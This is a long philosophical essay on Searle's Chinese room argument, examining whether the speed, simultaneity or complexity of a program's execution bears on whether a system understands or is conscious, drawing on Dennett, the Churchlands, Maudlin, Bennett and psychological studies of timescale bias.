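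To answer him, a defender of strong AI has to maintain that minds differ from cakes in this respect. On this view, a mind depends on which states of a system cause which others, and any material that preserves this causal pattern will do. The pattern has effects because it belongs to physical things, but more than one kind of hardware can have it. Searle's choice between abstract symbols and particular hardware leaves out this position. Boden wrote that the effects a program has when it runs give it "a toehold in semantics". Searle concedes that symbols in a running machine cause the next step, but he denies that any number of such steps could add up to understanding. The example of the magnet cannot show whether he is right.

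The pattern of causes is the same whether each step takes ten seconds or a billionth of a second. Anyone who defends the luminous room in this way must therefore accept that, if the pattern produces understanding in the fast computer, a room whose operator reproduces it also understands.

### How far the magnet takes the critics

The man pumping a magnet in the dark room is already producing electromagnetic waves. If he could pump it fast enough, the waves would become visible. The comparison suggests that the Chinese room might already understand Chinese without anyone noticing. It does not support the idea that speeding up the operator would create understanding where there had been none.

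The comparison with light gives poor support to the constitutive claim, which Dennett defended separately and on different grounds. A critic might argue that "light" in everyday speech means visible light, so the room really is dark until the frequency rises, and that understanding likewise begins only above a certain speed. But the boundaries of visible light depend on human eyes, and bees see ultraviolet light that we cannot. If the minimum speed for understanding were a boundary of this sort, it would depend on who was observing the room, and the operator's system could understand perfectly well by the standards of a slower observer.

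The comparison also fails because slowness weakens the waves but not the computation. When someone turns a magnet half as fast, the power of the waves falls to a sixteenth, so slow waves are feeble as well as invisible. The rulebook has no counterpart to this physics, and an operator who takes twice as long over each step reaches exactly the same answer. The magnet therefore gives no reason to believe that a slow room would have only a faint degree of understanding, though a reader might infer this from Churchland and Churchland, who have Maxwell speak of luminance of a feeble "grade or quality".

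A more general limit is that the same defence is available for almost any claim. Somebody who believes that stones think, very slowly, could also tell doubters that audiences would once have laughed at Maxwell. Scientists accepted Maxwell's theory because of its predictions and Hertz's experiments. The main evidence that the Chinese room understands is that its answers are good, and the two sides disagree about whether good answers are evidence of understanding. If the luminous room argument succeeds, Searle has not refuted strong AI, but strong AI still lacks the kind of support that Maxwell's theory eventually received.

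### Experiments on speed and the attribution of mind

Psychologists can test part of the evidential claim without settling what a mind is. If speed influences our judgments about minds, people should see less of a mind in something that moves at an unusual speed. Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007) reported four studies of this effect in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*.

In one study, 240 students and pedestrians marked on a line how fast various things move and how much each appears to have a mind. Between them, they rated 22 things, including sloths, hummingbirds, wolves, vines and a rock. Out of 115 for mind, humans scored 108, a Venus flytrap 32 and a rock 6. The further a thing's perceived speed was from that of humans, the less mind people saw in it. This held among animals alone, where the slowest and the fastest both scored lower than those in between, and brain weight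 did not explain it. But people already have opinions about wolves and sloths that may have nothing to do with speed.

The researchers therefore showed 63 students slow, medium and fast films of robots, moving shapes and plastic figures such as Godzilla. The medium speed matched the rhythm of human walking. The slowest films ran about fourteen times slower than that and the fastest eight times faster. Students rated how conscious, thoughtful and intelligent each figure seemed and how intentional its behaviour was. They gave the highest ratings at medium speed and were especially reluctant to see a mind in the fastest figures.

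A third group, of 49 students, watched real people walking down a street in Cambridge, Massachusetts, at about half normal speed, normal speed, or one and a half times normal speed. The students judged the people walking at normal speed to be the most intelligent and competent, and to most clearly have a mind. This time, when the same students compared all three speeds, they judged the slowest walkers lowest.

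In the last study, 94 students watched a cartoon of a purple blob oozing down a street and eating objects. The blob's speed was the same in every version, but the people in the background moved at the same speed as the blob, about a third as fast, or more than three times as fast. Students attributed more of a mind to the blob when the people moved at its speed. The effect was small and barely reached statistical significance. If it is real, people's judgments about whether something has a mind depend more on its speed relative to the humans around it than on its actual speed.

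Morewedge and colleagues suggest that the bias exists because it is useful. Guessing what another creature wants helps a person catch it, escape from it or copy it, but it helps much less with something so slow that anyone can walk round it or so fast that nobody can react. If this explanation is correct, it supports the evidential claim more than the ratings do, because we have no particular reason to expect a habit that evolved to pick out creatures worth anticipating to be accurate about systems that take thousands of years to finish a sentence.

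Later work casts doubt on the effect. Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014), in *Timescale Halo*, argued that people think better of those who move at an average speed, attributing to them more positive and fewer negative qualities of every sort. On that account, the students who gave slow walkers lower ratings were not perceiving less mind in them. Another study, which used only walking speeds within the normal human range, did not reproduce the bias.

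### What the experiments can support

Even if the bias is as strong as the original studies suggest, it supports only half of the evidential claim, that speed affects our judgments. An experiment can measure how much mind people attribute to a figure, but it can show that they are mistaken only if we know independently how much mind the figure has.

Nearly everyone would agree that the plastic Godzilla and the purple cartoon blob in two of the studies have no mind at any speed. The people who saw them move slower or faster than a human pace rated their minds lowest, and so came closest to the truth. The mistake in these two studies was seeing a mind in something because it moved at a human pace. The street scene is different because everyone in it has a mind, so the students who gave lower ratings to the slow walkers were being unfair.

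Searle could use the same bias to defend his argument. People are quickest to see a mind in something that operates at the pace of a real-time conversation, as a fast computer can. If the slow room's pace is a reason to distrust our judgement of it, we have as much reason to distrust the impression that the fast computer understands. Knowing about the bias is not enough to decide which of the two judgements to give up.

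The experiments also differ greatly from the Chinese room. Participants watched bodies move rather than reading answers to questions. The largest slowdown was about fourteenfold, far smaller than the operator's. Participants also gave ratings on a scale, so the results measure how much mind something seems to have, whereas Searle claims that the room has no understanding at all.

Studies of chatbots come closer, because they involve a delay between a question and its answer. In *Faster Is Not Always Better* (2018), Ulrich Gnewuch and colleagues compared a customer service chatbot that replied almost instantly with one that waited longer before more complicated replies. People found the delayed one more human and were more satisfied with it. In *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction* (2022), a laboratory experiment with 202 participants, Gnewuch and other colleagues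 found that a delay made the chatbot seem more of a social presence to people who had never used a chatbot, but less of one to people who had.

These results fit the idea that people compare a machine's timing with what they expect, and that their expectations change with practice. Slowness does not always make a system seem less mindful, since a pause of a few seconds can make a machine seem to be thinking. Morewedge and colleagues similarly suspected that slowness might not count against someone obviously deep in thought, such as a person meditating. But participants who call a chatbot human-like may mean only that it behaves as a person would, not that it understands them.

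A more direct test would use the Chinese room itself. Researchers could give different groups of readers descriptions of the operator and his rulebook that differ only in how long he takes to reply, then ask separately whether he understands Chinese and whether the room as a whole does. If the answers about the room changed with his speed and the answers about the operator did not, critics would have good evidence that speed affects the intuition they distrust. They would still need a separate argument that the room understands.

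## The case that speed is part of intelligence

In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett argued for a version of the constitutive claim, that speed is part of intelligence. On his view, we may credit one machine with a mind and deny one to another that runs the same program, merely because the first is faster. Critics who distrust our intuitions about the slow room, by contrast, can still believe that it understands Chinese.

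Dennett began with two propositions that he thought Searle's supporters were confusing:

- Proposition S, which Searle holds, is that no computer program by itself could produce mental states with content, as a human brain does.
- Proposition D, which Dennett defends, is that nobody could program an electronic digital computer to control the "swift, intelligent, intentional activity" of a normal human being, as a human brain does.

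Dennett considered S incoherent. He was not convinced that D is true, but he thought it would be foolish to bet against it. Searle held almost the reverse. He conceded that, for all he knew, a device made of silicon chips could match the brain's behaviour perfectly in real time, but he maintained that it might still have no mind.

A supporter of strong AI can accept D without contradiction. The right program might exist even if every electronic computer that could run it were too slow to steer a body across a street.

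### From flat creatures to parallel machines

Dennett built his case for D in stages, starting with Edwin Abbott's *Flatland* (1884), a story about intelligent beings in a two-dimensional world. A critic had objected that such beings could not exist, because intelligence requires a richly connected brain, and on a flat surface even five things cannot all be wired to one another without two wires crossing. The critic was right about the wires, since five things need ten connections and a flat surface has room for only nine that do not cross. A thousand things need 499,500 connections, and a flat surface has room for only 2,994.

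But signals can share a crossing by taking turns, as cars do at traffic lights. The mathematician John von Neumann had proved that a universal computer, one that can run any program, is possible in two dimensions, and John Conway had built one in his grid world, Life. A flat creature could therefore have a brain as richly connected as ours, but its signals would often have to wait. Dennett concluded that only something three-dimensional could control behaviour as fast as a human's.

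Nearly all ordinary computers in 1987 were *serial*, meaning that they did one thing at a time. A serial machine can in principle compute whatever any computer can, but Dennett argued that it would take too long to recognise patterns or search a large memory, even if its signals travelled at the speed of light between parts a microscopic distance apart. The brain is a *parallel* machine, with millions or billions of channels that can all be active at once. He inferred that only a massively parallel processor could do what the brain does at the brain's pace, and he offered this as a scientific likelihood rather than a proof. Finally, he suggested that only living neurons might be fast enough, but this depended on the speculation about molecular computing inside neurons, which he thought unlikely.

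The slower design can perform the computation at every stage of this argument. It fails only because the world does not wait for it.

### One program on two machines

Dennett compared the slow computer to the missile defence system that the American government planned in the 1980s to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. He imagined someone defending the plan by saying that engineers could definitely write the software, although it would run a thousand times too slowly. A calculation that had to be finished in one minute would take nearly 17 hours, and an intercontinental missile lands after about half an hour. Here, he argued, the "right program" must mean one that can run fast enough to handle its inputs as they arrive.

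Dennett imagined two machines running the same program, one of them about a million times slower than the other. He suggested that the slow one might be made of beer cans tied together with string, an example he borrowed from Searle. If the fast machine takes a second to respond to a braking car, the slow one takes eleven and a half days. Only the fast machine can guide a body through the world, so Dennett thought we may call it "literally a mind" and withhold that "honorific" from the slow one.

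Dennett denied that a mind appears through some mysterious effect once a machine passes a critical speed, though the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad has complained of a "cult of speed". Dennett cared about *relative speed*, a system's speed compared with the pace of the events it must deal with. If those events happened a hundred times more slowly, an intelligent creature could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing. The beer-can machine would likewise regain its standing if the world around it slowed down enough.

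It follows that a machine can gain or lose a mind without any change inside it. Suppose someone puts the beer-can machine in charge of a forest, where a decision about which trees to fell can wait eleven days. The machine now responds in time to everything it has to handle. This result is strange if having a mind is a fact about the machine itself, but it poses little difficulty if Dennett is talking about practical intelligence, since many abilities depend on surroundings. When Dennett called "mind" an honorific, he may have meant that it is partly a title we give to systems we can deal with.

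Another passage in *Fast Thinking* suggests that speed is less essential than this. Dennett wrote that if computers proved too slow to be intelligent in our world, researchers could still claim to have "uncovered the essence of mentality", and their only difficulty would be running realistic experiments. If a program that runs too slowly can contain the essence of mentality, speed looks more like something a mind needs in order to be useful than part of what a mind is.

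Searle told Dennett in correspondence that "control powers by themselves are irrelevant", and that a robot that got around successfully might have no mental life. Dennett answered that no outside evidence could then reveal whether anything had a mind. For all anyone could tell, only right-handed people might have minds, while left-handers' brains merely copied the behaviour, and asking the left-handers would not help. He concluded that Searle's real subject was consciousness, although Searle presented his argument as one about meaning. This criticism does not concern the room's speed, so even if Searle's conception of the mind makes minds undetectable, speed may not be part of the right conception.

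### Van Gelder and cognition in real time

The philosopher Tim van Gelder connected thinking with time more closely than Dennett did. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), he compared two ways of keeping a steam engine at a constant speed. In the first, a device measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a correction, adjusts the steam valve and starts again. The second is James Watt's governor, in which the engine turns a spindle with two weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and narrow the valve, and when it slows down, they drop and open it. The angle of the arms and the speed of the engine affect each other continuously, so there are no separate steps of measuring and calculating.

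Van Gelder suggested that cognition may be more like Watt's governor than like the calculating device. He and Robert Port described the cognitive system as "a structure of mutually and simultaneously influencing change" that includes the brain, the body and the environment (quoted in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*). Supporters of this view complain that a program specifies the order of its steps but not how long they take. According to *The Place of Time in Cognition*, they object that a model made of such steps needs extra assumptions about timing to describe how thinking unfolds.

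If van Gelder is right, the operator in the Chinese room performs the steps in the correct order but lacks both speed and anything that corresponds to the continuous interaction between a speaker and a listener. A computer that ran the program quickly would still lack that interaction. Van Gelder's objection therefore counts against strong AI as well as the room, whereas Dennett used speed to defend the computer.

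The steam engine supports this objection less than it seems to. A calculating device also keeps an engine steady if it completes each cycle before the speed has changed much, and digital controllers do this in modern cars. If the controller ran a million times slower, it would open the valve because the engine had been running slowly eleven days earlier. Again, the controller has to be fast relative to the engine, and a fast enough computer can meet that requirement.

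In *Theories of structure versus theories of change*, Mitchell replied to van Gelder that a full account of cognition will need both computation and continuous change. Van Gelder left the matter to experiment. In a later article, he defended the hypotheses that thinking beings are systems of continuous change and that scientists can understand them as such, but he concluded only that the first "may well be" true.

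### Slowing a person and slowing the world

If a woman and everything around her slowed down a million times, including the people who talk to her, the air that carries their voices and the clock on her wall, a three-second sentence would last 35 days. Her brain would take a million times longer to process it, but she would still answer at what everyone in the room considered the right moment, and she would still catch a ball thrown to her. To an observer outside, the people in the room would look as still as statues. But no one in the room could detect the change with a clock, and it is hard to name anything she would have lost.

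If only the woman is slowed down by a factor of a million, including her senses and her body, a three-second sentence seems to her to last three millionths of a second, and a year about half a minute. Day and night alternate more than eleven times a second. She cannot hear speech or reply to it, and a ball thrown at her hits her before she has seen it. She is as helpless as Dennett's slow machine. Dennett mentioned a milder, real case when he asked whether some people with Parkinson's disease are demented or merely very slow, and noted that the condition is crippling either way.

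But she can still understand whatever stays in front of her long enough, even though she can no longer follow speech or act in time. A short story that once took her ten seconds to read now takes nearly four months. If it is Schank's story about the burnt hamburger, she can work out by the end that the man did not eat it, and it would be odd to say that she has not understood the story because she read it slowly.

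If she were slowed down tenfold, an ordinary voice would be an unintelligible chirp to her, but a recording played at a tenth of its normal speed would sound normal, and she would understand it as well as she ever did. The recording slows down one sentence for her, as Dennett wanted to slow down the whole world. A slowed recording of a thrown ball would not help her catch it, because catching a ball, unlike understanding a sentence, requires her to act before the ball lands.

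At a tenth of her former speed, the woman could still answer questions about the recording, explain a joke in it and correct a mistake, and she would do so for the same reasons as before. None of these abilities depends on a deadline. A defender of the constitutive claim could deny that she still understands. Our judgement of the case becomes less reliable as the slowdown grows, but the defender still has to explain why understanding would disappear at some greater slowdown if every relation among her thoughts stays the same.

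Speed can also matter to understanding through the relative speeds of a system's parts. If a listener recognised words ten times more slowly while her short-term memory faded at its usual rate, she would forget the beginning of a long sentence before reaching the end. The operator in Searle's original room does not have this problem, because his notes do not fade, but an operator who has memorised the rulebook would have it in an extreme form.

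### Maudlin's thousand-year cycle

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, imagined a far slower machine than Dennett's. It runs one cycle every thousand years. For 999 of those years it lies in widely scattered pieces, and then someone assembles it for a single step. The whole computation might take billions of years, but it is still the same computation. Anyone who thinks that running a certain program is enough to produce a toothache must accept that this process includes a toothache. Maudlin found that "exceedingly odd", but saw no way to turn the oddness into a "rational objection".

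Maudlin's claim is narrower than the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, which covers thinking as well as consciousness. He said only what would follow if running the right program were enough for experience, and he denied that it is.

Maudlin's reason for rejecting the computational theory of consciousness has nothing to do with speed. He described a machine called Olympia that goes through one particular run of a program by moving a simple device along a row of water troughs, filling some and emptying others. A huge amount of spare machinery would take over if any trough were unexpectedly full or empty, but on this run it never moves. If someone jams the spare machinery beforehand, the run looks exactly the same, yet Olympia is no longer running the program, because it would have gone wrong had a trough been different. A supporter of the theory must therefore say that jamming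 idle machinery removes an experience such as a toothache. Maudlin rejected the theory because he thought that experience at a given time depends only on the physical activity at that time.

Pruss (2020), in *timeless flow of consciousness*, considered the opposite extreme. Perfectly rigid gears would transmit motion instantly, so a mechanical computer made of them could do all the computation of a lifetime in one turn of a crank. If running the computation is enough for consciousness, someone could have many years of experience in no time. Pruss concluded that either computational theories are false or the flow of consciousness does not require real time, though he suspected that the argument might confuse real time with time outside the mind. Nobody could build such a machine, because real gears bend, but it illustrates that a purely computational theory leaves out duration.

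Some researchers think duration matters. *Causal Event Networks* (2014) proposes that consciousness requires a minimum density of computation in space and time, and that a thinking process cannot be broken into separate stretches of time. On this view, Maudlin's scattered machine would have no toothache. Awkwardly, the proposal also implies that when the woman and her surroundings slow down together, the density of computation in her brain falls a millionfold, so she might lose consciousness while continuing to talk about how she feels.

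Maudlin's essay also suggests why speed might matter to some mental properties and not to others. A toothache is an event that lasts for a period, whereas Maudlin described intelligence and understanding as more like dispositions, or standing tendencies to act in certain ways. Some dispositions, such as the ability to return a tennis serve, have a built-in time limit. Whether understanding Chinese requires speed depends on whether that ability has one too.

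The encyclopedia's example of extraterrestrials who think a thousand times faster than we do suggests that slowness does not rule out understanding. To them, one of our three-second sentences would seem to last fifty minutes, and their replies would take only milliseconds. By Dennett's standard we would be practically stupid in a society run at their pace, but we would understand English as well as we do now. Dennett could agree, because he made speed a condition of intelligence and of deserving to be called a mind, and did not argue separately that slow readers fail to understand words.

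### Machines that act in real time

D is partly a prediction about engineering, so later machines are relevant to it. Dennett said he would bet a considerable sum that anything with the real-time cleverness of C3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*, had an organic brain controlling it, either inside it or at a distance. His confidence came partly from Sejnowski's estimate that the brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Sejnowski doubted existing electronic technology could ever reach that speed, and thought computers might have to use light instead.

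Electronics did reach that speed. A single H100, a processor Nvidia introduced in 2022, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> simple arithmetical operations a second. It does thousands of them at once, as one would expect from Dennett's argument about parallel machines. The comparison with the brain is as rough as Sejnowski's estimate, but anyone who defends D on raw speed alone now has to argue that the brain does far more than Sejnowski supposed.

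Computers also drive cars through city traffic and translate speech as people talk. These achievements count against D but don't refute it, because D covers the whole range of what a normal person does at normal speed. A car that drives well but cannot clear a table or comfort a child does only a small part of that. If engineers build a C3PO, Dennett will lose his bet, but this will not undermine his view of the mind, because he held that a computer with the right program and enough speed to control a body literally has a mind.

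According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Paul Thagard claimed that robotic cars had already refuted the Chinese room argument. They can hardly have done so, because Searle had conceded that a machine might imitate human behavior perfectly in real time.

### Models that answer better when they take longer

Since late 2024, several companies have offered language models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that o1, its first such model, did better at competition mathematics the longer it worked on a problem. The slower answer from these models is often the more intelligent one, which seems to contradict the idea that slow thinkers are stupid.

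The contradiction comes from confusing the number of steps with the time each step takes. A model that takes longer in this sense performs more steps. Suppose a problem needs 10,000 tokens of reasoning. A computer that produces 100 tokens a second finishes in 100 seconds, and one that produces ten a second reaches the same answer in nearly 17 minutes. If both must answer within a minute, the faster one can write 6,000 tokens and the slower one only 600, so the faster one will probably do better. Speed improves the answer only when there is a deadline, as Dennett's account of relative speed predicts.

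More computation does not have to take more time. OpenAI also reported that o1 solved 74 percent of the problems in one competition with a single attempt at each, and 83 percent when it made 64 attempts at each and gave the most common answer. A company with enough processors could run all 64 attempts at once.

Models that write out their reasoning lengthen the delay in the Chinese room but do not change the question of understanding. An operator running a model with 7 billion parameters by hand would need about 44 million years to write out 10,000 tokens of reasoning. If the extra reasoning improves the computer's answer, it improves the operator's answer by the same amount.

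### Whether consciousness needs things to happen together

Bennett (2026), in *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, connects consciousness with timing in a way that does not depend on speed. Most programs do at least some of their work one step after another, while a moment of experience seems to contain many things at once, such as the colour, shape and movement of a red ball rolling past. Bennett asks whether the physical ingredients of such a moment must also occur together.

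He represents a moment of experience as a set of ingredients, each of which is true or false at any given step, and considers a short window of steps. The ingredients can fit into the window in two ways:

- For every ingredient, there is some step in the window at which it is true.
- There is some step in the window at which every ingredient is true.

Meeting the second condition guarantees meeting the first, but not the other way round. If one ingredient is true only at the first step and another only at the second, both have occurred but never together. Bennett uses the name *Chord* for the view that consciousness requires the ingredients to be true together, like the notes of a chord. He calls the alternative, which allows them to occur one after another, *Arpeggio*.

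To apply this to machines, Bennett defines a system's *concurrency capacity* as the largest number of its parts that can be active at one step. An experience that requires *n* parts to be active together never meets the Chord condition in a system whose capacity is less than *n*, however long the window. A strictly serial computer has a capacity of one, so if Chord is true, it cannot have any experience that needs two or more parts active at once, even if it behaves exactly like a conscious being.

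Bennett counts time in steps rather than seconds, so speed makes no difference to this result. The lone operator in the Chinese room fails the test even if a drug makes him billions of times faster. The 1,400 students in Dneprov's stadium are slow, but they might pass it for some experiences because many of them work at once.

In a related paper, *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*, Bennett adds that the ingredients must influence one another within a fixed window of time. This limits how large a conscious system can be, since signals need time to cross it. Signals travelling at ten metres a second cover only a metre in a tenth of a second. Here speed matters, but only relative to the length of the window. If signals travelled a million times more slowly and the window lasted a million times longer, the limit on size would be the same.

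Bennett's evidence for Chord comes from neuroscience. In some experiments, researchers show people an image so briefly, or hide it so well with other images, that the viewers notice it only some of the time. When they do notice it, distant areas of the brain briefly fall into rhythm with one another, even if activity within each area is much the same as when they don't. In dreamless sleep, a magnetic pulse to the brain produces a strong response that does not spread. Bennett says these findings do not prove Chord, and he treats it as a working assumption that he might have to give up.

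The evidence shows that consciousness is accompanied by coordination between brain areas, but Chord requires more than that. Areas that share a rhythm of forty cycles a second can exchange signals within each 25-millisecond cycle without all the relevant activity ever happening at the same instant. Brains may also need a shared rhythm only to pass information around, in which case a machine that did this another way could do without the rhythm. *A temporal access code to consciousness?* (2017) even associates conscious activity mainly with serial processing and unconscious activity with parallel processing, since most people cannot consciously follow two ideas at once. That need not contradict Chord, because each moment in a series of thoughts could require many neurons to act together.

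A result in the preprint of Bennett's own paper suggests a more serious objection. Bennett proves there that if each ingredient, once true, stays true until the end of the window, then all of them are true together by the time the last one appears. A serial computer stores its results in memory, where they stay until something overwrites them, and the operator writes his on paper. If the ingredients of experience are stored results, both the computer and the operator can satisfy Chord. Bennett's argument rules them out only if the ingredients are activities, which stop when the part responsible goes idle, and his theorem does not establish which they are.

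An experience of things happening together also may not require anything to happen together in the brain. A diary entry can record that the bell rang and the lights went out at the same moment, even though its author wrote the words one after another. Along similar lines, Dennett and Kinsbourne argued that the timing of events in the brain should make us give up familiar intuitions about the stream of consciousness. Bennett could reply that a reader has to put the diary's words together, but the brain has no further reader to do this.

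Bennett proposes building two systems that behave identically, one with many parts active at once and one that works serially, and measuring how long each takes to bring the ingredients together. Engineers could take these measurements, but they still would not know whether either system was conscious, and they would need to know that to choose between Chord and Arpeggio. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which applies the two views to AI systems, acknowledges that nobody can directly observe whether an artificial system is having an experience.

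Bennett also notes that real machines are not perfectly serial. A modern processor has billions of transistors, many of which switch simultaneously, so whether it counts as serial depends on the level one examines. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) recommends looking at how a system's processes are organised, because researchers can in principle compare organisation across very different physical materials. Such a theory could treat simultaneity as relevant, but it would have to explain why simultaneity matters at one level and not at another.

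If Chord is correct, a room with a single operator cannot have any experience that requires two parts to act at once. This is a claim about experience rather than understanding. Searle, who thought genuine understanding has to be conscious, could conclude that the room understands nothing. Someone who thinks a system can understand Chinese without experiencing anything could accept Chord and still believe the room understands.

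## The case that the program's complexity matters

A program is equally complex however slowly it runs, so a critic can agree with Searle that speed is irrelevant and still object that the Chinese room is too simple. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett argued that readers find it obvious that nothing in the room understands Chinese because they imagine a much simpler program than Searle's argument requires.

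Searle stipulates that the program passes the Turing test, but he makes little use of this in his own examples. In his Scientific American article, the people outside ask for the operator's favourite colour, and the operator hands back a reply that it is blue, though he also likes green a lot. A single stored sentence would be enough for that exchange, but not for the conversation Dennett substituted.

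### Explaining a joke

Dennett's interrogator tells the room a joke. An Irishman finds a magic lamp, and a genie grants him three wishes. He asks for a pint of Guinness, and the glass refills as he drinks. When the genie grows impatient and asks about the second wish, the Irishman says he will have another one of these. The room answers that the joke is funny but that it finds ethnic jokes in bad taste. The interrogator then insists that the room explain why the joke works, and it explains it well.

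To produce that explanation, the program has to keep track of at least the following:

- The glass will go on refilling for ever, so the man already has all the stout he can drink. The joke leaves the listener to work this out.
- The man wants stout, a second glass would give him nothing he lacks, and he has not realised it.
- Real lamps do not contain genies, but in a joke it would be a mistake to object.
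- People in pubs order another of the same when they have enjoyed the first, which makes the man's blunder a natural one.
- The room has already complained about the joke and declined to explain it, and the interrogator has asked again.

Dennett sketched how a program might do this. The words "Did you hear about" would activate small subprograms, which programmers call demons, that each wait for a particular pattern. Some would identify the opening of a joke and give a low priority to complaints about magic. Others would retrieve standard stories about genies, with their usual expectations. The punch line would upset those expectations and bring in the more ordinary script for asking for seconds. Other demons would react to the ethnic stereotype and lead to the complaint about taste.

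Small changes to the story would show whether a program really works this way, because a program that had merely stored an explanation would repeat it in every version. If the first wish had been for an ordinary pint, the second would be sensible and there would be no joke. If the glass took an hour to refill, a thirsty man would have good reason to want another. Dennett had his imaginary program raise a similar complication, that the Irishman might be planning a party at which one glass could not refill fast enough for all the guests.

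The room's answer also includes the claim that it laughed in spite of itself. Dennett's sketch includes subprograms for detecting jokes, but nothing that corresponds to being amused. A program can correctly explain why people laugh without having laughed itself, so even a very good answer leaves some doubt about what went on inside the room.

### The step from small programs to large ones

Dennett thought that readers reach Searle's conclusion by relying on an assumption they don't notice. They see correctly that any understanding in the room would not belong to the operator, and that no piece of program small enough to picture easily contains anything like understanding. They then assume that no amount of additional program of the same kind could add up to understanding.

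People who believe that an immaterial soul does the understanding can accept that assumption, but materialists cannot, because they think that a brain understands although it is made entirely of parts that do not. Searle holds that brains cause minds, so he too has to reject it as a general principle. He can still deny that symbol manipulation in particular ever amounts to understanding. Dennett's argument does not refute that denial, but it shows that Searle cannot defend it by assuming that large things must lack whatever their small parts lack.

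Dennett wrote that if complexity did not matter, there would be a much shorter argument against strong AI: a pocket calculator does not understand Chinese, any conceivable computer is just a giant pocket calculator, so no computer could understand Chinese.

The parody works because nobody would accept the conclusion on those grounds. Its weak point is the claim that a computer is a giant calculator. If an engineer made a simple calculator a million times larger by adding more digits, it would add longer numbers and do nothing else. To turn it into a computer, he would have to change how its parts work together, so that it could store instructions and choose the next one according to earlier results.

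Searle could also object that he never argued from small programs to large ones. His operator can follow any program, and understands no Chinese however complicated the program is. That is true of the operator, but Dennett was asking about the whole system. Searle relies on the reader's judgement about the system, which may well depend on what sort of program the reader imagines.

Dennett's claim about the joke is about evidence. The philosopher Stephen Clark accused him of presenting witty conversations as proof that computers understand. Dennett (1993), in *Living on the Edge*, replied that he had offered no such proof, and that Searle had introduced the imaginary program able to pass the Turing test. He said he had only spelled out what such a program would have to contain. Dennett thought that if a reader who has grasped this no longer has any idea whether the system understands, then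 the reader's original certainty came from imagining an irrelevant case.

This standard may be too easy to meet, because a long enough description can make readers unsure of almost anything. Someone who studied the thousands of rules in an income tax program might begin to doubt that it understands nothing about money simply because he could no longer keep the rules in his head, which is a poor reason to abandon a judgement.

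Dennett recommended thinking about large programs at an intermediate level, in terms of demons and scripts instead of individual symbols. Each demon is a routine that does a small job, to which we can attribute a little "quasi-understanding". He thought it easier to imagine real understanding emerging from many such jobs than from billions of zeros and ones. He asked whether this was cheating. It would be if the demons needed minds of their own, but each can be built from simpler routines, and those from simpler ones still, until the simplest do only what an ordinary switch could do. Searle would answer that "quasi-understanding" is just a convenient way for us to talk about the routines, and that no understanding is present at any level.

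Dennett also warned readers about his own thought experiments, which he called more art than science. He thought they had one advantage over Searle's, because most of them were meant to help people conceive of new possibilities, whereas Searle's was meant to convince people that something is impossible. The difference is real, but it limits what Dennett gained from the joke. A reader who can now imagine that the system understands has learned that this is conceivable, and would need other evidence to decide whether it is true.

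### Turing's atomic pile

"Complex" can mean that a system has many parts, has parts that influence one another in parallel, is organised in layers, or contains a great deal of knowledge. A calculator with more digits is complex only in the first sense, while Dennett's joke program needs layers and knowledge.

Turing suggested in 1950 that size might produce a threshold. He was discussing Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what we tell it to do. He compared a mind to an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. A neutron that enters a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a pile above the critical size the disturbance keeps growing. Turing thought that most human minds are below critical size, since they produce on average less than one idea in reply to each idea presented to them, and that a few are above it and may respond to one idea with a whole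 theory. He asked whether a machine could be made to do the same.

The arithmetic explains why a gradual change can have a sudden effect. If each neutron in the pile produces an average of 0.9 more, one neutron from outside leads to a total of ten, counting itself. If the average rises to 0.99, the total is 100. Above 1, the chain can grow until something stops it. A larger pile has a higher average because a smaller share of neutrons escapes through its surface, so adding more of the same material can push the average past 1.

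However, size has this effect only in the right material. A heap of lead bricks will never become critical, however large it gets. Turing's threshold also concerned how many ideas a mind produces, which an observer can count. He did not claim that a machine begins to understand words when it passes a certain size, so his comparison gives little support to a constitutive claim about the number of parts. It does show that someone who has watched only small systems may be badly wrong about large ones, which is what the evidential claim needs.

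### The gymnasium and the brain-sized crowd

Critics of Searle who saw promise in neural networks thought his room had the wrong kind of complexity, because one man does one thing at a time. Searle answered with the Chinese gym, a hall full of people who speak only English. Each does the work of one unit or connection in a neural network, and together they give correct answers to Chinese questions. Searle saw no way for the system as a whole to learn what any of the Chinese words mean.

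Churchland and Churchland objected that the lack of any individual in the gym who understands Chinese proves nothing, since no neuron in an English speaker's brain understands English. They also objected that the gym was too small. The human brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, each with more than 1,000 connections on average. With one person for each neuron and a fast-running child for each connection, Searle would need at least 10<sup>14</sup> people, the populations of more than 10,000 Earths.

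The objection about size is fair if the gym is supposed to imitate a brain. But Searle was also replying to claims about the networks that researchers were building in 1990. These often had only hundreds of units, and a real gymnasium could have held enough people to imitate one. A reader who finds no understanding in a gym of that size may be right, but still can't judge whether the larger crowd needed to imitate a brain would understand.

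Churchland and Churchland thought that if someone assembled the larger crowd and copied every pathway in a human brain, the result might be a large, slow and oddly made brain that still worked. They thought we should then assume by default that it would think, though they admitted that their theory of how brains work might be wrong. Kurzweil, whose crowd of a hundred trillion people is the same size as theirs, was more confident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that it would "certainly" be correct to say that such a system knows Chinese. He was more cautious about consciousness, and said only that we could not rule it out.

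According to the encyclopedia, the physicist Roger Penrose imagined a crowd as large as India's population carrying out the program, and he drew the opposite conclusion. He found it very implausible that carrying out a program could produce a "disembodied" understanding that had no effect on the consciousness of the person carrying it out.

India has only about one-seventieth of the people needed to provide one for each neuron, but it has plenty for the translation model with 7 billion parameters. Each inhabitant would look after about five parameters and do about ten operations per token. If that activity did produce an understanding of Chinese, there would be no reason to expect any inhabitant to notice it, because each does so little of the work. Penrose's point has more force against the memorising operator, who performs every step himself.

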